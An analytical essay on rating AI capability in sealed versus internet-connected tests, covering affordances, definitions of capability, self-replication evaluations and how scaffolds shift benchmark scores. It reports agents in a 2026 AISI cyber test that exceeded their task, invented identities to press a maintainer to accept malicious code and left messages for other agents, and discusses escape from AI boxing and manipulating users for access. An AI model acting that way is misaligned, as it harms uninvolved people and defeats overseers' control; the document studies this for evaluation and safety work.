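# Rating an AI system's capability in isolation or by what it could do once connected to a network

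## What is rated, and what a network adds

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, and its result, usually a score, becomes the system's rating. Evaluators can run a sealed test, in which the system can reach nothing outside the test environment, or a connected test, in which it can reach the live internet and, through it, software, online services, other AI systems and people. The same system can get quite different ratings in the two settings, so anyone who wants to know how capable or dangerous it is has to decide which rating to use.

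*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested twelve language models on 321 questions from Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.7% when it had to answer each question in one go, without tools. When it could use a computer terminal and the web over many steps, it scored 87.6% and rose from eleventh place to seventh. The model was the same both times, but with web access it could look up Japanese tax law, and the site it opened most often was the government's database of statutes.

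GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.7 without web access and 87.6 with it. The lower score is closer to what the model can do on its own, and the higher one to what a tax office's client would get. Both are valid, but the 30-point difference is not due to the web alone. The second setting also added a terminal and many more steps, and Sugiura and colleagues reported each model's best result from two or three different software set-ups. The choice between the two kinds of rating had become a practical one for safety testers by October 2026. By then the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had switched off internet access for its cyber tests, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had done so for all its internal evaluations.

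### Models, systems and what surrounds them

Strictly, an AI model is only the trained network, a very large file of numbers called weights. A language model takes in text and gives back text. An AI system is a model together with its prompts, scaffold, memory and data stores. The chat window on a bank's website is an AI system, and another bank might build a rather different one on the same model. Every test measures a system, since somebody has to write at least a prompt. But people often use the two terms interchangeably, and the exam scores above are listed under the model's name.

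The scaffold (some sources say "harness") is the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and act over many steps. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) places it between the language model and the outside environment. The model writes a command, say to search for a statute, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model submits an answer. A system that works through a task like this, without a person directing each step, is an AI agent.

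A scaffold is of little use if there is nothing for it to reach. The field has borrowed the word "affordance" for a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a system. The term is central to *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Its example is internet access; a payment account would be another. A system's affordances determine which of its capabilities it can exercise at the moment. A model may write excellent emails, but it cannot send one without a mail account. People disagree about whether to define "capability" as what a system can do with the affordances it has (contextual capability), with those it could also obtain (reachable capability), or with any at all (absolute capability).

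A benchmark, such as *JFinBench*, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can. It matters because a low score can mean either that the system lacks the ability or that the evaluator asked badly. Sugiura and colleagues did elicitation by running every model at its highest reasoning setting and keeping the best of several scaffolds.

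A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might require stricter filters and better protection against theft before releasing a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The rating then determines whether a model reaches that threshold. Such thresholds are hard to set. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still lists practical thresholds for biological and chemical risk among the things researchers need to work out. It pairs them with studies of uplift, which is how much better people perform with an AI system than with the resources they already have.

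### What a network supplies

Internet access gives an AI system several affordances, and a test that went wrong in July 2026 shows most of them. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks and defence, and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. It had deliberately left the internet open, partly so that the agents could download the tools they needed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents went beyond the task and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

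A network first supplies information to look up, such as the text of a statute or, in the AISI case, who maintains a given piece of software. A model already holds some of this information in its weights, so its score with search on reflects both what it knew and what it found. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how models scored on search benchmarks with their search tools switched off. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started from 20.4% and gained 49.4 points.

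Software that a system can download or call provides a different kind of help from a page that explains a method, because a finished program does the work, while the page leaves the system to carry out the method itself. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) deliberately separates the two. The benchmark consists of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or relocating a sequence of earthquakes. Agents may search and read a copy of the web frozen on 1 October 2026, but they may not download packages, code, data or models, and all other network access is off. An agent can therefore read about a published method for locating earthquakes, but it has to build its own version with the tools already on its machine. This is one of many possible levels of access between "sealed" and "connected".

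A network can also give a system means of acting, such as accounts, messages and payments. Information and software improve the answer a system gives its user, while an account lets it change something for people who never asked it anything. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) says that a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, while an agent can do harm directly, for instance by hacking a website. In the AISI incident, the agent sent messages and files to real people through accounts on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and an online file-transfer service.

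A network can also supply more computing power, which alone can raise a score. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits from 1/128 of each task's allotted time up to the full amount, and every model scored higher with more time. On five of the tasks, going from half the allotted time to all of it added 10 points for the two models they compared. The best performer on the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2, used an average of 211 million tokens (word fragments) per task. In a sealed test, the evaluator sets that budget. A connected system with a way to pay could in principle rent machines or pass part of the work to another company's model, and the evaluator's limit would no longer apply.

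Finally, a network connects the system to other agents and people. One agent in the AISI test left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found these and used them. People can also help, knowingly or not. A stranger on a forum may answer a technical question, and a maintainer may approve a piece of code. Such help is harder to credit to the system than a downloaded program is, because the helper brings its own abilities. A person can also refuse, as the maintainer did.

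### Two meanings of "contained"

Evaluators run most agents inside some kind of sandbox. AISI's agents worked on virtual machines, simulated computers that kept them away from AISI's other systems, and AISI stresses that none of them tried to break out. But the agents also had access to the open internet, so they were contained from AISI's own network but not from GitHub. Describing an agent as contained therefore requires saying which systems it is contained from.

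A second ambiguity, which matters more for ratings, is whether containment is a fact about a test or a promise about deployment. In a test, the evaluator configures the machine, and can check and report that the system had no route out while it produced its score. A promise about deployment is that the system will have no more access in use than it had in the test, and somebody has to keep that promise for as long as the system is in use. Apollo Research lists staged deployment, prompt filtering and effective security among the ways to constrain affordances, and recommends an audit of any proposal to change them.

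How far a developer can make the promise depends on how it releases the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that a company may serve a bare model, which users then combine with other components to make something more agentic. The developer has even less control over how a model is used if it releases the weights for anyone to download. For example, whoever runs a copy of GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weights model, decides whether it has a terminal and a web connection.

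A test can be more or less restrictive than ordinary use. An exam without tools is more restrictive than the ordinary use of most agents. AISI's cyber test was less restrictive than public use in at least one respect, because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour in the public versions, to see the most the models could do.

The idea of deploying an advanced AI only in confinement, usually called AI boxing, is much older than these tests. The system runs on an isolated computer with a few narrow channels to the outside, and perhaps only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have recommended boxing only as a supplement to giving the system acceptable goals, because boxing makes a system less useful and a very capable one might escape by hacking or by persuading someone to let it out.

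### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability rating does not establish how a system will behave. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, cooperativeness and the habit of answering as an expert without the necessary knowledge. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), AI evaluation has so far dealt mostly with capabilities.

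Capability and propensity also call for different mathematics. In the usual model of capability, a system's chance of success on a test item rises with its ability, so more is always better. But a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. Romero and colleagues therefore give each item a lower bound *b<sub>l</sub>* and an upper bound *b<sub>u</sub>* on a scale from −3 to +3. A system should succeed on the item if its propensity *θ* lies between the bounds and fail if it lies outside them, provided that nothing else about the system affects the result. A question about a pension fund might require enough caution to avoid a reckless bet, but not so much that the money is never invested.

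AISI's incident involved both capability and propensity. It showed that an agent could invent identities and use them to pressure a stranger. The agent did so without being asked, which is evidence about propensity, but weaker evidence than it may look. In a number of the runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear impossible by permitted means, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. The other 112 runs suggest that these agents do not often do such things under those conditions, but they provide very little evidence about whether the agents could.

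### Who uses ratings

Researchers use capability ratings to compare models and track progress. Developers and regulators use them to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and firms use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks, as Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). Ratings also help to set safeguards, through thresholds like the one for pathogens above. A higher rating may mean stricter filters, fewer users with access or tighter security around the weights.

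Carro and colleagues treat auxiliary tools, the method of access, the token budget and the hardware as the "operational context" of an evaluation, separate from the identity of the system under test. Under this scheme, GLM 5.3 Flash has two ratings, each listed with its conditions. That is probably enough for a researcher, and a tax office can use the rating whose conditions resemble its own. But a developer with a single threshold and a release date still has to choose which rating to use.

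## What it means to say that a system can do something

A developer's two ratings of what one system can do may both be right, because "can" can mean different things. Someone who says that a friend can drive may mean that she has a licence or that she has a car outside. Philosophers have been analysing sentences like this since at least 1910, mostly as they apply to people. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted one of these analyses to AI models.

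Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More precisely, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across examples of the task when aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. The background conditions are everything in a test apart from the model and the question, such as the wording of the prompt, the settings for choosing each word, and the scaffold.

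### Trying, and succeeding reliably

By "trying" to do X, Harding and Sharadin mean only that doing X explains the model's output better than doing something else would. They do not claim that models have intentions, and their test uses behaviour alone. The evaluator alters the input and watches the output, which should change if the alteration matters to the task and otherwise stay the same.

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt had begun with an instruction to answer 57 whatever the question, the model would still write 57, but replacing 23 with 24 would make no difference. Its correct answer would then be no evidence that it can add, because it was repeating a number. A model that tried to add but forgot to carry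 a digit would pass this test of whether it was adding, even though its sum would be wrong.

Evaluators need such a test because models often answer correctly for reasons other than having the capability in question. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had largely memorised a dataset of questions about cause and effect, so researchers could learn little about its causal reasoning from its answers. BERT, an older language model, scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts, such as checking how many words the statements shared. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

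Models also fail for reasons other than inability. Developers train them to refuse some requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries, while its success rate when it tries stays much the same. Their evaluation procedure therefore discards every output that doesn't count as an attempt under a test the evaluator chose in advance. The evaluator repeats this under several sets of background conditions, and the model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the questions it attempts under at least one of them. The evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs. If a model refuses 95 questions out of 100 and gets the other five right, it has succeeded on every attempt, but those five may have been the easiest.

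The word "reliably" rules out luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that picks every word at random whatever the question. It has a tiny chance of writing a correct proof, so if one success were enough, UNIFORM would count as able to do nearly anything. They do not set a required success rate, and they think the right rate depends on the capability. A single situation in which a model produces hate speech may be cause for concern, while an accountant would want a much better record from a program before letting it handle the books unsupervised.

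The account has trouble with a model that never tries. Safety training might be so effective that no prompt could get hate speech out of a model. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability, and Harding and Sharadin accept this. They point to a fix from the philosophical literature, which requires that some action practically available to the agent would typically lead to X if the agent tried it. For a text-only model, they suggest measuring an action's availability by the probability that the model writes text that counts as that action.

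Nothing a language model writes counts as sending an email unless a scaffold acts on its text. On the repaired account, then, the software around a model helps determine what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin do not draw out this consequence for connected systems.

### General and specific abilities

A concert pianist on a train can play the piano, in the sense that she has the skill, but she cannot play now because there is no piano. Philosophers would say that she has the general ability to play (Harding and Sharadin call it "generic") but lacks the specific ability to play on this occasion. In Harding and Sharadin's baseball example, Jian may be able to hit a home run without being able to hit one on the next pitch.

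An ability can also be blocked. Most people can break a vase, but not while it is wrapped securely in thick bubble wrap. Philosophers say the wrapping "masks" the ability, which is there again when the wrapping comes off. Harding and Sharadin say the same about content filters. Suppose a perfect filter stops a harmful output every time the model is about to produce one. The model and filter together cannot produce the output. In that deployment, the model lacks the specific ability to produce it but keeps the general ability. This matters to anyone setting safeguards, because a thief who copies the weights does not have to copy the filter.

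A specific ability can also exist without the general one. Harding and Sharadin describe Kevin, an auctioneer's employee who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen every vase in the place before and remembers which is which. He couldn't do this at another auction house. A model that has memorised every question it will be asked in use is in the same position. Specific abilities are therefore not just the general ones minus whatever the circumstances prevent.

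Harding and Sharadin mainly analyse general abilities, but they accept that developers often care more about what a model can do in the setting where people will use it. To find that out, an evaluator should choose questions like those the model will receive there, hold fixed whatever users cannot change, and vary the rest, which in an ordinary chat application is only the prompt.

For general abilities, the definition requires only "some" set of background conditions, so much depends on which sets are allowed. Harding and Sharadin define the model as only the mathematical function that scores each possible next word. They treat everything else as background conditions, even the tokenizer, the software that splits text into the pieces a model processes. They regard this boundary as largely a convention. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that whatever stays the same across all evaluations of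 a model can count as part of it, and that a very complex scaffold may amount to a new model. Carro and colleagues adopted this division for their own scheme, so they list plugins and token budgets as the context of an evaluation.

The definition does not settle whether the permitted conditions include a live web connection. It rules out only rigged conditions, such as a prompt that already contains the answer, by requiring that the model try. A calculator is not rigged in that way, because its result changes if 24 replaces 23 and stays the same if only the wording changes. A model that hands its sums to a calculator therefore passes the behavioural test for addition.

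A generous reading of "some set of background conditions" implies that any model that can operate a calculator can add. On a strict reading, which lets the evaluator vary only prompts and settings, the same model may be unable to add. The same choice arises with GLM 5.3 Flash's two exam scores, one with tools and one without. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions in which each does best. That would favour the higher score, but only if the evaluator may vary web access.

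This seems to me the main gap in an otherwise good account.

 It helps an evaluator decide whether a success counts, but gives no guidance on which connections the system should have had at the time.

### Contextual, reachable and absolute capability

Apollo Research includes a system's connections in its definition of capability. Its framework sorts behaviours, the useful things a system might do, by the affordances they require. Contextual capabilities are limited to what the system could do right now. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain. Absolute capabilities include what it could do with any set of affordances, even one it could never obtain.

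Apollo Research gives these definitions in words and diagrams, but they are easier to test as sets. Let *S* be a system, *A* a set of affordances, and *C*(*S*, *A*) the set of things that *S* could do with exactly those affordances. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is what the system holds now, then:

Contextual capability = *C*(*S*, *A*<sub>0</sub>)

For reachable capability, let *G*(*S*, *A*) be the further affordances that *S* could obtain while holding *A*. Start with *A*<sub>0</sub>, add whatever the system can obtain, and repeat the step with the larger set:

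*A*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *A*<sub>*n*</sub> ∪ *G*(*S*, *A*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Reachable capability = *C*(*S*, *A*<sub>0</sub>) ∪ *C*(*S*, *A*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ *C*(*S*, *A*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ …

Absolute capability = the union of *C*(*S*, *A*) over every possible *A*

The step must be repeated because one affordance can lead to another. An email account may be of little use by itself, but many online services require one. The process ends when the system can obtain nothing new. The three sets are nested because *C*(*S*, *A*<sub>0</sub>) is the first term of the reachable union, and every *A*<sub>*n*</sub> is one of the possible sets in the absolute union.

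Apollo Research illustrated the difference in 2023 with six-digit addition. In its example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, such as 483,917 and 268,456, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator, enter the numbers and report 752,373. The table shows how the definitions apply to this task from four starting points, assuming that nobody else helps.

| What the system has now | Contextual | Reachable | Absolute |
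|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because its files are in storage | No | No | Yes |
| A chat window | No | No | Yes |
| A web browser | No | Yes | Yes |
| A calculator, ready to use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With only a chat window, the system can obtain nothing further, so *A*<sub>1</sub> is the same as *A*<sub>0</sub> and the system still cannot do the sum. With a browser, *A*<sub>1</sub> contains the calculator, so *C*(*S*, *A*<sub>1</sub>) contains six-digit addition. The last column is "yes" in every row because one of the possible sets of affordances includes a calculator.

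The browser row is a little odd because the system already has the web, yet a calculator on the web counts as something it has yet to obtain. Apollo Research treats browsing as a contextual capability and addition by way of a web page as a reachable one, which means that opening a page adds an affordance. One could also reasonably say that web access includes every public page, and then the browser row would read "yes" three times. The line between contextual and reachable capability therefore depends on how finely the evaluator divides affordances. A connected test that runs for many steps will usually measure some of both.

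The word "could" in the definition of reachable capability also leaves several choices open. The definition sets no deadline, so it covers what a system might obtain in a year as well as in an hour. It sets no success rate, so what counts as "reliably" is unclear at every step. The repeated step only adds affordances, although money is gone once the system has spent it. A working definition would need a time limit, a minimum probability of success and a budget.

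A system's reachable capability can be large even when its contextual capability is small. Apollo Research gives the example of a dangerous system whose only connection to the world is a terminal through which it talks to researchers. If it were capable enough, it might persuade them to give it internet access. This is the old objection to AI boxing, that isolating a system limits the affordances it has but not necessarily those it could get. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, advise organisations to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances.

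### How much an evaluator may suppose

Under these definitions, giving a system new affordances never changes its absolute capability, because the union already covers every possible set of affordances. The terminal and web connection that GLM 5.3 Flash had for its second exam score therefore expanded only its contextual capability. Training can do the reverse. While a language model is learning from a fixed body of text, it can only predict that text, so its contextual capability hardly changes, but its absolute capability may grow a great deal.

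Taken literally, however, "any hypothetical set" is too broad, because it includes affordances such as a connection to a much more capable AI system or a team of willing chemists. A ten-line program that forwards every request and returns the reply would then have the absolute capability to do whatever they can do. Since one can always suppose a better helper, the union has no limit, and every system that can pass on a message has the same absolute capability. Absolute capability is therefore no use for rating systems, since it would be the same for the forwarding program and for Claude.

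One repair is to count what a system could do with any allowed affordance on a list, instead of with any possible affordance. The list might contain a browser, a terminal, a payment account with a fixed sum in it and the other AI models on the market. This gives a definite answer, but one that depends on the list, which will go out of date as new tools appear. Calling the result "absolute" capability would therefore be slightly misleading.

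Another way to repair the definition is to exclude any affordance that does the task by itself. Cole and colleagues' engineering benchmark has a rule of this kind, a ban on downloaded software. But the rule would also exclude the web calculator in Apollo Research's own example, because the calculator does all of the addition. Whether a tool's work should count as the system's own is itself disputed, and a definition that has to settle that question first will not be very useful.

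Another option is to subtract a baseline by crediting the system only with what it can do that the forwarding program cannot do with the same affordances. The obliging chemists then add nothing to any system's rating, since the forwarding program could have asked them too. The web calculator still counts, because the forwarding program cannot find the page and fill in the boxes. This method works well for comparing models, but it leaves out too much for assessing safety. A harm that even the forwarding program could do with a given connection is still a harm, though it would be mostly due to the connection.

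The admissible list is probably the best of these repairs for a capability threshold, because it is the only one that still counts everything a system might do in the actual world. It also requires the evaluator to write down what the rating assumes.

Stix and colleagues seem to rely on a restriction of this kind without stating it. They define a system's capabilities as what it can do when evaluators elicit its best performance and it has sufficient resources. They write that capabilities have "some absolute limit", and that affordances partly determine how close a system gets to that limit in a given context. There would be no such limit if any resource at all could be added.

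Prompts cause a further difficulty. Apollo Research counts the prompt as part of the system, so a new prompt makes a different system, which may have different absolute capabilities. Its example is a model with no skill in cyberattacks whose developer puts the manual for some attack software into its prompt. The model can learn from the manual, so its absolute capabilities grow. But if the same manual is on the web, the original system could have read it there with a browser, which absolute capability assumes it has. Putting the manual in the prompt should then have added nothing. Leaving that web page off the admissible list avoids the contradiction, but it also makes a system's absolute capabilities depend heavily on what the list includes. For an agent that reads as it works, the boundary between what it is and what it has access to is not firm.

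Stix and colleagues also separate affordances from permissions, which are the actions a system is authorised to take. A system may have access to a social media site and be able to read its posts without having permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no access to the site. A permission's effect on capability depends on how it is enforced. If the account is read-only, *C*(*S*, *A*) no longer includes publishing. If the only barrier is an instruction not to publish, the system can still do it, and whether it will depends on its propensities. The agents in AISI's cyber test had access to the open internet but no authorisation to use it to approach real people, and some of them did so anyway.

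### Whether systems can obtain affordances themselves

An evaluator can test contextual capability by running the system with what it already has. Reachable capability depends on *G*, what the system can obtain for itself, and the only way to learn much about *G* is to let systems try to obtain things under supervision. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment at ARC Evals, now called METR, that tested four agents, three running on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude.

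The researchers were interested in autonomous replication and adaptation, their term for a system's ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change its approach when one fails. In the notation above, the repeated step goes on for a long time, with each round paying for the next. Kinniment and colleagues warn that it may be much harder to put any bound on the capabilities of such a system, because one has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years.

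They wrote 12 tasks that they thought were easier than replicating in the wild, so any system that could replicate should manage most or all of them. Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs. Nine runs succeeded completely and three succeeded partially. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the ten most-read BBC articles of the day. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture, installing an open-source language model on a rented server, and getting a consenting student's login with a phishing email.

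The failures were often basic. Agents got stuck in loops, lost track of their credentials or made up answers. One agent attempting the phishing task focused on a different person with the same name as the target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate and adapt on their own, and the results support that conclusion.

The study's design limited it as a measure of reachable capability, though. The agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, and in most of the tasks the researchers gave them the accounts they needed. Those tasks show what an agent could do with affordances it had been given, which is closer to contextual capability. With only one run per task, the study also provides little evidence about reliability. When an agent refused a task, a human overseer changed the refusal so that the agent would carry on,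 because the aim was to test ability rather than willingness. In one run of the phishing task, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

Kinniment and colleagues also said that their results set no upper bound on what the models themselves could do, because someone else could build a better scaffold, train the model further or start from a larger one. They had some evidence that further training could help. The public version of GPT-4 completed a few more of the tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and harmless, not to do this kind of work.

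Later results suggest that the caution was justified. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These are simplified tests of whether a system can copy itself across computers without help. By default, AISI ran each task ten times per model, which measures reliability better than a single run can. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures are about a year old. AISI found no evidence at that point of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, so the increase is in what systems can do when asked.

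The 60% figure should not be read as the chance that a system could spread in the real world, because AISI simplified the tasks and a chain of steps is harder than any one of them. If a system needed four affordances in a row and obtained each one 60% of the time, it would obtain all four only 13% of the time. Retries raise the chance of success. At a success rate of 5%, twenty independent attempts give a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. How often a system can try therefore matters about as much as how good it is, and that depends on how long it runs and whether anyone is watching.

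What a system can obtain also depends on people who have nothing to do with the model. *G* shrinks for every agent when a cloud provider tightens its identity checks, and grows when a company opens its service to AI agents. Kinniment and colleagues listed new tools that help language models use online services as one way the same model could produce more dangerous agents. A rating of reachable capability can therefore go out of date even if the model's weights don't change.

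## How much tools, web access and scaffolds change a score

A model's test scores can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. To keep track of what is changing, write a score as *s*(*M*, *A*), where *M* is the model and *A* is everything else about the test, including the scaffold, the tools, web access, the token budget and any filters. (*A* covers more here than in the definitions of capability, where it stood only for affordances.) The gap between two sets of conditions is then:

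gap(*M*) = *s*(*M*, *A*<sub>1</sub>) − *s*(*M*, *A*<sub>0</sub>)

GLM 5.3 Flash gained 29.9 points on the Japanese finance exams. Other models gained different amounts from the same change, which is how GLM could climb four places.

### How two models can swap places

Suppose two models, Heron and Wren, take a test of 100 factual questions. Heron knows 60 of the answers and Wren knows 45. When the evaluator switches on web search, Heron searches badly and finds 30% of the answers it didn't know, while Wren finds 80%.

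| Model | Correct without search | Added by search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Wren | 45 | 44 | 89 |

Heron is 15 points ahead without search and 17 behind with it. In general, if *k* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly unaided, and *f* is the share of the rest that it gets right by searching, then:

*s*(*M*, search) = *k* + (1 − *k*)*f*

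After searching, the share of answers still wrong is (1 − *k*)(1 − *f*), and the model with the smaller share scores higher. Here that is Wren, at 0.11 compared with 0.28 for Heron.

When two models rank differently under two sets of test conditions, neither ranking is the true one. An evaluator could average each model's two scores, but the ranking would then depend on the weights, and choosing those is much the same problem as choosing the conditions. One model ranks higher overall only if it is ahead under every set of conditions that matters, which does happen, particularly when it is much stronger than the other.

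### Early estimates

In 2024, METR tried to measure how much capability a developer, or a thief with stolen weights, could add to a model after its initial training, in order to judge how large a safety margin evaluators should leave. It ran a series of GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, which ranged from simple programming to hard science questions with web browsing allowed. The version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text succeeded 5% of the time. After OpenAI's further training, the model succeeded 30% of the time with much the same basic scaffold.

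METR then changed the scaffold, adding tools for browsing and editing files, among other things. In the most elaborate version, the agent proposed eight actions at every step and took the one scored highest by a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings. The success rate rose by 8 percentage points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

In the notation above, OpenAI's training changed *M*, and this had a larger effect than METR's changes to *A*. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model's performance dramatically once it has been competently trained to act as an agent. But METR's simplest agent could already run commands and Python code, so the experiment did not compare tools with no tools. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, and a better prompt would have narrowed the first gap.

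Davidson and colleagues had proposed a different unit in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If *M*<sub>*K*</sub> is a model trained with *K* units of computing power, the compute-equivalent gain from a change of conditions is the number *c* for which:

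*s*(*M*<sub>*cK*</sub>, *A*<sub>0</sub>) = *s*(*M*<sub>*K*</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub>)

In a more recent analysis of scaffolds, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report that Davidson's team estimated some enhancements to be equivalent to increasing training compute 10 to 100 times. The team's estimate for LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible sequences of actions, was about 10 times.

Expressing a gain as the increase in training that would match it is useful because five points may be trivial on one benchmark and enormous on another, while a tenfold increase in training has a known cost. The matching increase still depends on the benchmark and the starting model. Sometimes no increase would match the gain. For example, a web search may answer a question about last week's election, but no amount of extra training before the election would have enabled the model to answer it.

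### Three scaffolds on one benchmark

METR's agents are now several generations old. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison using five newer models and registered the predictions in advance. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that call for web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each model was to attempt 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times under each of three scaffolds.

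The first scaffold was a plain loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. In the second, one model served as a planner, an actor with tools, and a rater that checked the answer and could send it back. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools, then started afresh and carried it out. The table shows the percentage of Level 2 questions each model answered correctly, excluding attempts that a fault in Anthropic's service spoiled.

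| Model | Plain loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 scores highest with the plain loop, Opus 4.7 with the rater, and Gemini with the separate plan. The leading models' confidence intervals overlap, so these results suggest but don't prove a reversal like Heron and Wren's.

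Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier questions, this held for Anthropic's models, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest of the three. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all. This may be because Opus already answered more than 80% of the easier questions with any of the scaffolds, which left little room for a better one to improve its score. If so, the gap may widen again whenever evaluators move to harder tasks.

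The 28-point gap for Opus needs some discounting because the fault spoiled 43 of its 258 Level 2 attempts with the rater and 53 with the separate plan, but none with the plain loop. If those attempts count as wrong, the gap falls to 14 points. The fault occurred after the software had cleared earlier web addresses from the model's context, which suggests that the lost attempts were long and probably harder than average, so the real gap may well lie between 14 and 28 points.

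The plain loop also had different tools, with a browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and their scores differed by 1 point for Opus, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. Much of Opus's gap between the plain loop and these two scaffolds may come from their better tools, or from the planning that both add in different forms. The experiment's design can't separate the two effects.

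Chance also contributes to the gap between the highest and lowest of three scores, so there will be a gap even when the scaffolds are equally good. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be due entirely to chance, since no two of its scaffolds differed by a statistically significant amount.

Even so, a gap of this size would not be unusual. Pimpale and colleagues (2025), whom Starace cites, reported that one Claude model scored 33% with weaker elicitation and 62.2% with stronger elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

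### Scaffolds across many benchmarks

Gundlach and colleagues covered more benchmarks but had less control over the conditions. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models under more than one scaffold and records accuracy and cost. Their data covered 18 models, tested on benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and scientific reasoning.

The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. This does not show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. All 18 models came from four leading developers, and differences between models would probably have explained more of the variation if the sample had included much weaker ones. Most of the scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether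 a high score reflects a good scaffold or an easy test.

In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for one benchmark matched the accuracy of a general-purpose scaffold at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving with about two years of falling prices for AI models. Some other specialised scaffolds improved accuracy only by using many more tokens.

A scaffold that helps one model may not help another. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a scaffold in which the agent debugs its own code made all the models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, switching to a scaffold designed for web research helped some models and hurt others. The models' ranking hardly changed between scaffolds on SciCode, another scientific benchmark, but it changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks.

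Ndzomga (2026), whom Starace also cites, tested 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that rank order stayed stable even when absolute scores became harder to predict. The two findings conflict, possibly because the models were more closely matched in one study than in the other. It would be unwise to assume either that a ranking will survive a change of scaffold or that it won't.

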